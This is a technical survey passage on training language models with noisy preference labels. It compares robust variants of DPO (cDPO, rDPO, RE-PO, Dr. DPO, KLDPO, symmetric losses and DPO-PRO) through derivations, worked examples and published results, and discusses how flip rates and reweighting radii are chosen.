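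Held-out accuracy is a poor way to estimate the true flip rate because it depends only on the signs of the margins, and with unlimited data every ε below one half gives the same signs. A search over ε finds the value that trains best under a given budget, which may not be close to the share of wrong labels.

In TRL, a widely used training library, the developer sets the flip rate by hand. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a single setting, label smoothing, that produces either cDPO or rDPO depending on the chosen loss, so the same value can make a model less or more confident. The current page, *DPO Trainer*, documents the setting for rDPO and one unrelated method, with 0.1 as a typical value. The default is zero, which makes rDPO identical to plain DPO.

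Published noise levels are often higher. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for disagreement among annotators about similar responses, so using such a figure as ε would count that disagreement twice.

### When the rate is wrong

The next table gives the target margins for different assumed flip rates in the earlier comparison, which has a true flip rate of 10% and a true reward gap of 2.20.

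| Assumed rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | infinite |

Underestimating the flip rate does rDPO little harm, since the result lies between plain DPO and the right answer. Overestimating it is more dangerous. Once the assumed rate reaches 0.18, flips would account for every label against the recorded majority of 82%, and no finite margin is optimal. A smaller overestimate is enough to cause this when the comparison is more clear-cut. cDPO never recovers the true gap at any positive rate, but its error grows slowly and always makes the gap too small.

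A single rate can also be right on average but wrong for particular pairs. If half of the comparisons have no flips and the other half have a 20% flip rate, assuming 10% throughout makes rDPO overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

### Estimating reliability during training

Several recent methods try to learn the error rate along with the preferences, but the labels alone don't determine it. A recorded share of 82% could come from a 90% preference with 10% flips, or from an 82% preference with none. For a flip rate ε, the recorded share must lie between ε and 1 − ε, so one very lopsided comparison puts an upper limit on ε. Choosing among the values below that limit requires information or assumptions beyond the labels.

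Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, rely on the language model's own margins. They give each annotator k a reliability η_k, which is one minus that annotator's flip rate, and alternate between two steps. The first computes the probability that each recorded label is correct,

w = ησ(m)/(ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)).

The second trains on the loss wℓ(m) + (1 − w)ℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + (1 − w)m. It also moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels. RE-PO is therefore cDPO with a separate smoothing rate for each pair, and that rate changes as the model learns.

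With η = 0.9, w is 0.55 for pair 5, and the push is w − σ(m) = 0.43. This matches the exact-likelihood push in the earlier table because the procedure is a standard way to maximize that likelihood. In the DPO version, w is always larger than σ(m) while η is above one half, so the push always points towards the recorded label, though it fades to 0.02 at a margin of −6. Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns training towards the opposite label, but here any reversal has to come from what the model learns on other pairs.

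They prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting value if the model's margins already match the noise-free preferences. This strong assumption supplies the missing information. At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, so w equals η on every pair and the estimate does not change. If the model memorizes its labels, w approaches one and the estimate implies that the annotators make no mistakes.

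In a controlled test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added random flips and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones, including when one annotator's labels were clean and another's were increasingly noisy. The researchers also trained larger models on preference data without added flips and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with reference answers and adjusts for length.

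| Model | DPO | With label smoothing (cDPO) | rDPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 44.1 |

Here rDPO does worse than DPO and cDPO does slightly better, the reverse of their order on Anthropic HH. RE-PO's lead on Mistral depends on the starting value for reliability. Starting from 0.9 gave 35.5, but 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave between 30.9 and 31.4. The main results use the best setting, so it is safer to expect a gain of 2 or 3 points over DPO than 7. On MultiPref, where 227 identified annotators each have their own reliability, RE-PO beat DPO by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama.

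RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, goes further by allowing labels to be reversed. It gives each pair its own reliability, which starts at one, and adds a penalty for lowering it. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so if the model contradicts a label strongly enough, that pair's reliability can drop to zero and the pair then trains the model toward the opposite preference. The method first divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread to keep confident models from flagging more and more pairs.

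Suppose the penalty on the five example pairs tolerates disagreement of up to one unit of spread and levels off at a reliability of 0.5. If the margins stay fixed, pair 5's reliability falls from 1 to 0.78, 0.64, 0.47 and then 0, while the other pairs' reliabilities don't change. But with 10% flips and accurate margins, pair 5's label had only a 45% chance of being wrong. The proof that RW-DPO recovers the true preferences requires typical margins to grow faster than log n, which rules out datasets where most pairs are close.

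Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, use a small neural network to learn a weight for each pair. In principle, positive weights are enough to undo the flips. In the example with 82% recorded agreement, giving the majority's labels 1.98 times the weight of the minority's restores the true margin of 2.20, without rDPO's unbounded loss. Their proof that training can find such weights assumes a second dataset with clean labels. In practice, they replace this dataset with a consistency test, which translates each prompt into Chinese and back and rewards weights that keep the model's preferences stable. A model that always prefers the longer answer would also be perfectly stable, so the test would not detect that bias.

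Repeated labels from several people offer firmer ground. If annotators 1 and 2 make independent errors at rates ε₁ and ε₂, they agree on a share A₁₂ of comparisons, where

2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

A third annotator gives three such equations for three unknown rates. For example, if the three pairs of annotators agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of comparisons, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, calculated without using the language model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more general version. It alternates between estimating each annotator's error probabilities and estimating the underlying preferences, then weights the training pairs accordingly. The calculation assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that errors are independent. If annotators share a taste for longer answers, they agree more often, which lowers the estimated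 error rates.

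## Which annotator errors each objective guards against

A wrong label affects training by pushing on its pair's margin. The table gives this push for labels that the model confidently agrees with (m = 3), is undecided about (m = 0) or confidently rejects (m = −3). Xu, Ye and colleagues derive the same expressions for DPO, cDPO and rDPO.

| Objective | Push on the margin | m = 3 | m = 0 | m = −3 |
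|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| KLDPO (KL worst case), τ = 1 | e^(−m) | 0.050 | 1 | 20.1 |
| Dr. DPO (KL best case), β′ = 1 | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Label-only worst case, ρ = 0.1 | σ(−m) − ρ if m > 0, σ(−m) if m < 0 | −0.053 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.953 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | σ(−m) − ε | −0.053 | 0.4 | 0.853 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.172 | 0.625 | 1.078 |
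| Exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | (1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m)/((1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε) | 0.042 | 0.4 | 0.262 |

KLDPO and Dr. DPO also divide by the average weight in the dataset, so their numbers can only be compared within a row. KLDPO's gradient is about 400 times as large on the rejected label as on the accepted one. DPO's is 20 times as large, and Dr. DPO's is the same size on both.

### Uniform flips

At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO weights each pair by exp(−ℓ(m)) = σ(m), so its loss over the full dataset is

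−log((1/n) Σ σ(m_i)).

This falls whenever the average of σ(m_i) rises, so minimizing it gives the same model as minimizing the average of 1 − σ(m_i) = σ(−m_i). This is the sigmoid loss, a smooth version of counting the pairs that the model ranks against their labels.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove that uniform flips do not change the minimizer of this loss. The losses on a label and on its reverse, σ(−m) and σ(m), always sum to one. If a model's average loss on clean labels is R, flips at rate ε change the expected loss to

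(1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R) = ε + (1 − 2ε)R.

As long as ε is below one half, the model with the lowest R also has the lowest expected loss on the flipped labels, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extends the result to more than two classes and points out that it holds for any data distribution. The result therefore still applies when honest annotators disagree.

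The logistic loss lacks this symmetry. Its losses on a label and its reverse sum to 2ℓ(m) + m, which grows with the size of the margin, so flipped labels penalize confident predictions. A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. If ℓ(m) is convex, so is ℓ(−m), but symmetry would make ℓ(−m) equal to a constant minus ℓ(m), which is concave, and only straight lines are both convex and concave. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar uniqueness result for several classes and a method for making other losses symmetric.

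#### An example with four comparisons

Symmetry matters most when a model cannot fit every comparison separately. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, construct a small classification problem that also works as a preference problem. Suppose a reward model scores only accuracy and length, with one coefficient for each, and has to learn from four comparisons:

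| Comparison | Accuracy of the better answer, relative to the other | Length of the better answer, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 |
| B and C | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| D | +0.05 | +0.25 |

A model that scores accuracy alone ranks all four comparisons correctly. But if many annotators label each comparison and 10% of the labels are flipped, the DPO loss gives accuracy a coefficient of 2.92 and length a coefficient of 3.54. KLDPO at τ = 1 gives 1.27 and 2.01. Both models weight length more than accuracy and misrank B and C. A high accuracy coefficient incurs a large loss on A's flipped labels, while D raises the length coefficient.

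cDPO also misranks B and C, since it adds to the penalty that the flips already create. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 ranks all four comparisons correctly if it computes weights over the full dataset. So does rDPO, provided that the developer supplies the right flip rate.

Long and Servedio prove that such a dataset exists for every flip rate between zero and one half and for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss. Neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the coefficients prevents the failure. However, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear model rather than the loss. Long and Servedio also note that a model that could assign any scores could avoid it. This fits the earlier result that DPO with unlimited data and a fully flexible model ranks every pair correctly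 under uniform flips. A language model is far more flexible than a model with two coefficients, but its comparisons still share parameters, so the example doesn't show how much symmetry helps in practice.

#### What a symmetric loss gives up

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put symmetric losses directly into the DPO objective and call the result SymPO. They prove that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the resulting language model earns more true reward than its reference model. With the sigmoid loss, SymPO has the same minimizer as Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 over the full dataset.

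This guarantee is modest because it doesn't cover how much more reward the model receives. The sigmoid loss also doesn't capture the strength of a preference because, like Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, it has no finite target margin. Flips leave the minimizer unchanged partly because it doesn't depend on the size of the majority.

Other temperatures keep some of that information. For any β′, Dr. DPO over the full dataset has the same minimizer as the average of

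(1 − σ(m)^q)/q, where q = 1/β′.

This is the generalized cross-entropy that Zhang and Sabuncu propose in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) for q up to 1, which corresponds to β′ of 1 or more. It becomes the logistic loss as q approaches zero and the sigmoid loss at q = 1. Setting β′ = 0.5, for example, gives q = 2, which is outside the range they analyse.

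For two labels, their bound says that training on flipped labels can raise the expected loss on clean labels above its minimum by at most

ε(2^(1−q) − 1)/(q(1 − 2ε)).

The bound is zero at q = 1. At β′ = 2, it is 0.28 for a flip rate of 20% and 1.66 for a flip rate of 40%. No pair's loss can exceed 2 at that temperature, so the bound is of little use at the 40% rate. If 90% of annotators would prefer the same response in a comparison, a 10% flip rate lowers Dr. DPO's target margin at β′ = 2 from 4.39 to 3.03. The ranking stays the same, but the margin again depends on the flips.

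Zhang and Sabuncu chose intermediate values of q because symmetric losses can learn slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a symmetric loss reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes. This problem should be milder for preferences. An untrained classifier with 100 classes gives the correct class a probability of about 1%, which makes the symmetric loss's gradient about 100 times smaller than cross-entropy's. DPO training starts with a probability of one half for every label, and after normalization Dr. DPO's first gradient equals DPO's.

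#### The worst case and AdaBoost

KLDPO at τ = 1 weights each pair by exp(ℓ(m)) = 1 + e^(−m), so its loss over the full dataset is

log(1 + (1/n) Σ e^(−m_i)).

Minimizing this means minimizing the average of e^(−m_i), the exponential loss. AdaBoost minimizes the same loss by combining many simple classifiers, giving extra weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Long and Servedio write that AdaBoost has been widely observed to perform poorly on noisy data. The usual explanation is that it gives too much weight to mislabelled examples.

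Lower temperatures make the loss much steeper. At τ = 0.1, the highest value Xu and colleagues used for KLDPO, weights computed over the full dataset would make the push on a pair with a margin of −3 about 30 billion times the push on one with a margin of 0. If annotators make uniform errors and the model has learned to recognize the better response, most pairs with margins that low have wrong labels.

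### Worst-case training and correct rankings

KLDPO was designed to be robust to changes in the data, which might justify its sensitivity to wrong labels. But in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) question whether worst-case reweighting gives much robustness when the goal is to classify correctly. For preferences, that means ranking the two responses correctly.

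Suppose every misranked pair has a loss of 1 and every correctly ranked pair has a loss of 0. An adversary with a total-variation radius of ρ moves that much weight from correctly ranked pairs to misranked ones, which raises the error rate from R to R + ρ, capped at 1. The increase doesn't depend on which pairs the model misranks, so the model with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a general class of divergences that includes KL.

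In practice, developers train with a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, which they can minimize by gradient descent. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, worst-case training can still produce the same classifications as ordinary training. For example, KLDPO's target margin, Δτ/(1 + τ), is smaller than the true gap Δ but always has the same sign. For limited data and models, they prove that any solution of the worst-case problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. Their example of a loss steeper than the logistic is the exponential loss, which KLDPO uses at τ = 1.

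They conclude that the adversary has too much freedom when it can reweight each example separately, and they recommend reweighting groups instead. They tested both versions on eight classification datasets with linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. Reweighting individual examples raised the ordinary error rate on all eight, including from 10.0% to 11.5% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they changed the class proportions to make the error rate as high as possible, it beat ordinary training on only two datasets.

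Reweighting whole classes lowered this worst-case error on seven datasets and made almost no difference on the eighth. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Group reweighting, which Ramesh and colleagues later applied to preferences, is therefore more clearly supported than reweighting single pairs.

The criticism applies most directly to a reward model used only to pick the better of two responses. In DPO, the margin also determines how far the language model moves from its reference, so smaller margins can matter even when the rankings stay the same.

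### Near-tie errors

Reweighting does little about wrong labels on nearly equal responses. Pairs 3 and 4 of the five example pairs have margins of 0.2 and −0.2. If both margins are accurate, pair 4 has the wrong label. The losses are 0.598 for pair 3 and 0.798 for pair 4, both close to the loss at a margin of zero, log 2 = 0.693. At a temperature of 1, Dr. DPO gives pair 4 82% of pair 3's weight, and KLDPO gives it 122%.

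Setting β′ to 0.087 would cut the wrong label's relative weight to 10%. But a pair with a margin of 3 would then have about 560 times the weight of pair 3, so the model would learn almost nothing from near-ties.

The logistic loss already allows for near-tie errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the true reward gap is 0.2, annotators choose the better response 55% of the time. At the correct margin, their labels raise the margin with an average gradient of 0.55 × 0.45, and the other 45% of labels lower it with 0.45 × 0.55, so the two cancel. Both kinds of reweighting upset this balance, making KLDPO's target margins too small and Dr. DPO's too large.

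Near-tie errors are also less harmful than other errors, because the two responses are almost equally good and a model that learns the wrong ranking loses little. The error rate stays below one half however small the gap, so enough labels would still reveal the better response. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved a theorem for error rates that vary between examples but never reach one half. If some model can classify every example correctly, a sufficiently steep sigmoid loss still leads to correct classifications.

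When each pair has only one label, the model may become confident about a preference that a second annotator would have reversed. cDPO and the label-only worst case limit that confidence, and DPO-PRO does so more selectively if developers have several votes per pair.

The repeat-labelling study and the HelpSteer3 audit described earlier suggest that such errors are common. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates them for a related task, in which annotators judge which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. Its simulated annotators make more mistakes when the strengths are similar, which the paper describes as more realistic than uniform noise. This pattern is built into the simulation, so it is not further evidence about human annotators.

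### Style-driven errors

If annotators choose the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs where it is worse, and the model cannot tell these pairs apart, plain DPO trains the model to assign the longer response a probability of 0.7. The model then fits the 70 wrong labels well and the 30 correct labels badly.

Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 weights each label by its probability. The wrong labels get a total of 70 × 0.7 = 49 and the correct ones 30 × 0.3 = 9, so the correct labels' share of the weight drops from 30% to 16%. KLDPO at τ = 1 instead weights each label by the inverse of its probability. Both totals are then 100 (70/0.7 and 30/0.3), so the correct labels' share rises from 30% to 50%.

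| Objective | Weight on correct labels, starting from the plain DPO fit | Final probability that the longer, worse response wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30% | 0.70 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 16% | approaches 1 |
| Label-only worst case, ρ = 0.1 | 30% | 0.63 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 30% | 0.66 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 30% | 0.75 |

KLDPO makes the model less confident in the worse response, and lower temperatures bring the probability closer to one half without crossing it. None of these objectives makes the model prefer the better response, which would take other information, such as labels from annotators who don't share the bias.

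If annotators had followed length in only 30 of the 100 pairs, Dr. DPO would have raised the correct labels' share from 70% to 84%. It lowers that share when more than half of the labels are wrong.

#### Errors that depend on the source

Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses also handle one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. They reason that randomly swapping the two responses turns such errors into uniform flips at the average rate. This works if annotators favour whichever response comes first and the order is random, but not if the errors depend on the responses.

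Suppose GPT-4 gives the better answer in 40 comparisons and GPT-3 in the other 60. Annotators label the first 40 correctly but mislabel 24 of the 60, so 24% of all labels are wrong. If every label had the same 24% chance of being flipped, about 55 of the 100 would favour GPT-3, but here only 36 do. A model that can recognise which source wrote an answer but cannot judge its quality would then learn to prefer GPT-4, even with a symmetric loss. Swapping the order of the responses would not change this, because the errors would still fall only on comparisons that GPT-3 should win.

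The method of Xu, Ye and colleagues has a similar limitation, although it predicts a separate flip probability for each pair. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, neither of which changes if the annotator's choice is reversed. The features can therefore represent annotators who make more mistakes on long responses, but not annotators who favour the longer response. The researchers cite earlier work for the first pattern.

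#### Biases that the model learns first

Dr. DPO can also slow learning when most labels are correct. Suppose a dataset has 400 pairs in which the longer response is better, all correctly labelled, and 100 in which the shorter one is better, 70 of them correctly labelled. Overall, 430 of the 500 labels favour the longer response, so a model that has so far learned only about length gives every longer response a probability of 0.86.

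On the 100 pairs where the shorter response is better, the total push toward the correct ranking, using normalized weights, is then 56 under DPO, 213 under KLDPO at τ = 1 and 6 under Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. Dr. DPO corrects the mistake about one-ninth as fast as DPO because it gives less weight to pairs with high loss. The 70 correct labels have high loss under a model that relies on length, as labeling errors usually do.

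The direction of reweighting that helps depends on whether the model fits the wrong labels badly. It usually does when errors are scattered at random, which favours Dr. DPO. Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on such errors by swapping responses at random. When annotators repeat the same mistake, the model learns it and fits the correct labels badly, which favours KLDPO. If a dataset contains both kinds of error, a single temperature helps with one and makes the other worse.

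### Weights computed within a minibatch

The equivalences with the sigmoid, generalized cross-entropy and exponential losses hold when the weights are normalized over the full dataset. Training normally uses minibatches, and normalizing the weights within each one brings both methods closer to plain DPO. With a single pair per minibatch, the pair's weight is always one and both methods are exactly DPO.

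For the five example pairs, averaging over all possible minibatches of two gives pair 5 the following share of the total weight:

| Method | Single pairs | Minibatches of two | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Dr. DPO's minibatch weights quickly approach its full-dataset weights as the minibatch grows. At β′ = 1, it divides by the average of σ(m), which lies between 0 and 1 and varies little between large random minibatches. With 64 pairs, the standard deviation of this average is at most about 0.06. KLDPO divides by an average that a few very badly fitted pairs can dominate, especially at low temperatures, so its minibatch weights can remain far from the full-dataset ones.

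If every pair in a minibatch has a margin of −3, normalization makes Dr. DPO give each pair the same weight as DPO does. This is unlikely with random minibatches, but it could happen if a developer groups pairs by annotator and one annotator's labels are mostly wrong.

For KLDPO, minibatches limit the damage from a single wrong label because no pair can receive more than the whole weight of its minibatch, which is 16 times an equal share in a minibatch of 16 pairs. But at a flip rate of 10%, 81% of such minibatches contain at least one flipped label. At τ = 0.1, a pair whose flipped label has a very low probability under the model would receive nearly all the weight in its minibatch, unless another pair's label is about as improbable.

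## How the radius is chosen

Every method that reweights pairs needs a number to limit the reweighting. Mandal and colleagues set a radius directly, while KLDPO and Dr. DPO set a temperature, which determines the radius together with the losses.

### Radius and temperature

On the five example pairs, a temperature of 1 produces weights with a KL divergence of 0.34 from equal weights in the worst case and 0.14 in the best case. If further training doubled every margin, the divergences at the same temperature would rise to 1.15 and 0.25. At the first step of DPO training, every margin is zero, so the divergence is zero at any temperature.

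When the reweighting is moderate, both divergences are close to V/(2τ²), where V is the variance of the losses. For the five pairs, this is 0.26. Rearranging this approximation gives Wu and colleagues' formula for DPO's β, which they also use to argue that a larger radius means a smaller β′. They write it as an equation, but it is exact only in special cases, such as normally distributed losses.

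With a hard total-variation radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 20% of the weight even early in training, when losses differ by only a few thousandths, so the reweighting mostly follows noise. A temperature of 1 would leave the weights almost equal at that stage. Late in training, the losses spread out, and the hard radius stops the reweighting from growing with them.

A temperature is also measured in units of loss, so its effect depends on DPO's β. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen response by 20 relative to the rejected one. The margin is then 2 if β = 0.1 and 0.2 if β = 0.01. The same temperature therefore produces different amounts of reweighting at different values of β. Wu and colleagues kept β′ = 1 both on Anthropic HH, where β was 0.1, and on summaries of Reddit posts, where it was 0.5.

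### Translating a flip rate into a radius

Suppose annotators flipped a share ε of the labels, and an ideal reweighting gives those pairs zero weight and spreads the weight equally over the others. The ratio n·w_i is then 0 on the flipped pairs and 1/(1 − ε) on the others. Putting these values into the three divergences gives ε for total variation, −log(1 − ε) for KL and ε/(1 − ε) for chi-squared.

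| Flip rate | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | β′ that gives this KL on the five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.250 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.667 | 0.34 |

Choosing a radius to cover mislabelling therefore means assuming a flip rate. A developer who picks a KL radius of 0.223 has assumed that up to 20% of labels are wrong. If the developer fixes a temperature instead, the assumed flip rate changes with the margins. On the five pairs, β′ = 1 moves the weights as far as deleting 13% of the data would. After the margins double, the same temperature moves them as far as deleting 22% would, although no label has changed.

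A smaller radius can be enough when a dataset has many labels on similar comparisons. In the earlier example, a 10% flip rate turned a 90% preference into a recorded share of 82%. Reweighting the labels to restore the 90% share requires a radius of only 0.08 in total variation, or 0.025 in KL, because some flips cancel others.

Reweighting can delete a mislabelled pair but cannot reverse its label, since the reversed pair isn't in the dataset. So if 20% of 60,000 labels are wrong, perfect reweighting leaves 48,000 useful pairs, while perfect relabelling would leave all 60,000. Deletion also changes the mix of prompts if errors are concentrated in certain topics. For example, if a topic makes up 10% of the data and half its labels are wrong, with no errors elsewhere, deletion reduces its share to about 5%.

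### What else the ball contains

A ball large enough to contain the cleaned data also contains data worse than what the annotators supplied. Suppose pair 5 is the flipped pair. A total-variation ball of radius 0.2 contains both the weighting that deletes pair 5, with an average loss of 0.44, and the weighting that gives it a weight of 0.4, with an average loss of 1.19.

A total-variation adversary with radius ε can double the share of flipped pairs from ε to 2ε, and so can a chi-squared adversary with radius ε/(1 − ε). At the radii in the table, a KL adversary can raise the share further, from 10% to 26%, from 20% to 50%, and from 40% to 88%.

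The worst-case loss, 1.19 in this example, is thus a valid but loose upper bound on the loss for clean labels. Here the ordinary average gives a tighter bound without any adversary. Because losses are never negative, the average over the clean pairs is at most the overall average divided by 1 − ε, which is 0.777/0.8 = 0.97.

DPO-PRO has the same problem within each pair. Its chi-squared radius must be at least 0.043 to include a true preference of 90% when the recorded preference is 82%. But if the model agrees with the majority, the adversary at that radius lowers the preference to 74% instead.

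### Whether reweighting avoids estimating the noise

rDPO's flip rate is a constant in the loss, so applying it adds no computation. Finding a good value takes a search, but Dr. DPO also has a parameter to search over. Wu and colleagues nonetheless present Dr. DPO as a way to avoid the explicit noise estimation that rDPO needs, which they call computationally intensive.

There is a better argument for their claim. Suppose the model gives every clean label a margin of m and every flipped label −m. The two losses differ by exactly m, so Dr. DPO multiplies the ratio of flipped to clean weight by e^(−m/β′). With m = 3 and β′ = 1, the flipped labels' share of the weight falls from 10% to 0.5%, or from 40% to 3%. The same temperature therefore works at both flip rates, and the implied radius moves toward −log(1 − ε) without the developer supplying the flip rate ε. This agrees with the earlier result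 that the sigmoid loss has the same minimizer at every flip rate below one half.

The argument depends on the model separating clean labels from flipped ones. If m is 0.5, the flipped share falls only from 40% to 29%, and reducing it to 3% would require β′ = 0.17. Separation this weak is plausible on real preferences, since the DPO model of Wu and colleagues ranked only 64% of test pairs correctly on Anthropic HH without added flips.

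Their own ablation supports this, since the best β′ fell as they flipped more labels. They recommend β′ = 1 as a default that balances accuracy and robustness, but acknowledge that some applications may need a search for a better value. A developer can use the default without knowing the noise level, but choosing the best value requires much the same knowledge as choosing rDPO's ε.

### Radii for sampling error

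In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong use the size of the dataset to set the radius so that the worst-case average loss is the upper end of a confidence interval for the average loss in the whole population.

For a small chi-squared radius ρ, the worst-case average is the ordinary average plus √(ρV), where V is again the variance of the losses. An ordinary 95% confidence interval ends at the average plus 1.96·√(V/n). Setting these equal gives

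ρ = 1.96²/n = 3.84/n.

The corresponding KL radius is half as large, 1.92/n.

Kim and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model responses. The chi-squared radius for that many pairs is 0.000064, which is enough to delete about four of them. If 10% of the labels are flipped, deleting the 6,000 mislabeled pairs takes a radius of 0.111, about 1,700 times as large. This kind of calibration accounts for sampling error from which pairs were collected, which shrinks as the dataset grows, while the share of wrong labels does not.

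Xu and colleagues replace WDPO's adversary with a gradient penalty, relying on a theorem that assumes the radius shrinks as 1/√n. But WDPO is meant to cover the difference between annotators and future users, which stays the same when the same annotators supply more labels.

Sampling theory is more useful for the votes on a single pair. With k independent votes, the standard error of the soft preference q is √(q(1 − q)/k), so a chi-squared radius of 1/k lets DPO-PRO's adversary move q by one standard error. In the health-worker experiment, Kim and colleagues asked a judge model about each pair ten times and set ρ = 0.1, which allows a shift of exactly one standard error, though they don't give this as their reason. Repeated queries to one judge measure only its inconsistency, so a radius set this way doesn't account for mistakes the judge makes every time.

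### Values in published experiments

| Method | What the developer sets | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Temperature β′ | 1 by default |
| KLDPO, 1 billion parameters | Temperature τ | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| KLDPO, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Temperature τ | 0.005 and 0.01 |
| DPO-PRO | Chi-squared radius for each label | 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 |
| Label-only worst case for rankings | Total-variation radius for each ranking | 0.02 to 0.1 |

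The KLDPO rows come from the runs that Xu and colleagues scored on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Wu, Qian and colleagues reimplemented KLDPO as a baseline, tuned it on held-out data and chose τ = 1, which is 10 to 200 times the values in those rows.

#### Very low temperatures

In the five-pair example, pair 5 gets about 10^115 times the weight of pair 4 at τ = 0.005 and about 590,000 times at τ = 0.1. At both temperatures, pair 5 has nearly all the weight, and the KL divergence is log 5 ≈ 1.61, the maximum for five pairs.

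The real runs were probably less extreme at τ = 0.1, because the Llama models were trained with β = 0.01, which keeps the losses close together. Suppose the log-ratio differences between chosen and rejected responses have a standard deviation of 10 across a batch, or 0.05 per token for a 200-token response. The standard deviation is then 0.1 for the margins and about 0.05 for the losses. The formula V/(2τ²) gives a KL divergence of 0.125 at τ = 0.1, which is about the radius for a flip rate of 12%.

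At τ = 0.005 the formula gives 50, far more than any batch can reach, so at most a few pairs would hold nearly all the weight. That might explain why τ = 0.005 and τ = 0.01 gave similar scores on the 8-billion-parameter model, since halving τ changes little if one or two pairs already dominate each batch.

The convergence guarantee for KLDPO is almost useless at such temperatures. Xu and colleagues assume that the multiplier λ, which acts as the temperature, stays above some positive constant. Their bound on the squared error contains the square root of exp(L/λ), where L is the largest possible loss. L is at least log 2, because a label and its reverse cannot both have a loss below log 2. At λ = 0.005, exp(L/λ) is therefore at least 2^200, or about 10^60, and the bound would become useful only with more pairs than that.

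#### Radii on labels

The best radius for DPO-PRO depended on the noise. With a reward model as the judge, ρ = 0.008 had the highest win rate of the three radii tested when no noise was added, and ρ = 0.1 had the highest at the greatest noise level. Kim and colleagues describe this as the expected trade-off, but a developer who doesn't know the noise level still has no rule for choosing ρ. The radii they tested were also small compared with the noise. Flipping labels with probability 0.3 turns a 90% preference into 66%, and a ball centered at 66% needs a radius of 0.26 to include 90%.

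For rankings, the useful radius was much smaller than the share of corrupted labels. Wu, Qian and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on clean rankings and on rankings with one of two kinds of corruption, each affecting either 40% or all of the training data. A radius of 0.05 worked better than 0.1 in nine of the ten cases. Their adversary moves probability to a complete reversal of the model's ranking, whereas the corruptions only swapped two adjacent responses or moved one response to the top. Translating a flip rate into a radius therefore fails when the errors are milder than those the adversary can make.

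### Limits from the batch size

Weights computed within a batch of b pairs cannot have a KL divergence above log b. This limit is 4.16 for 64 pairs and 4.85 for 128, compared with 11.0 for weights over a dataset of 60,000. Once a KL radius reaches log b, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst pair, so raising the radius further has no effect.

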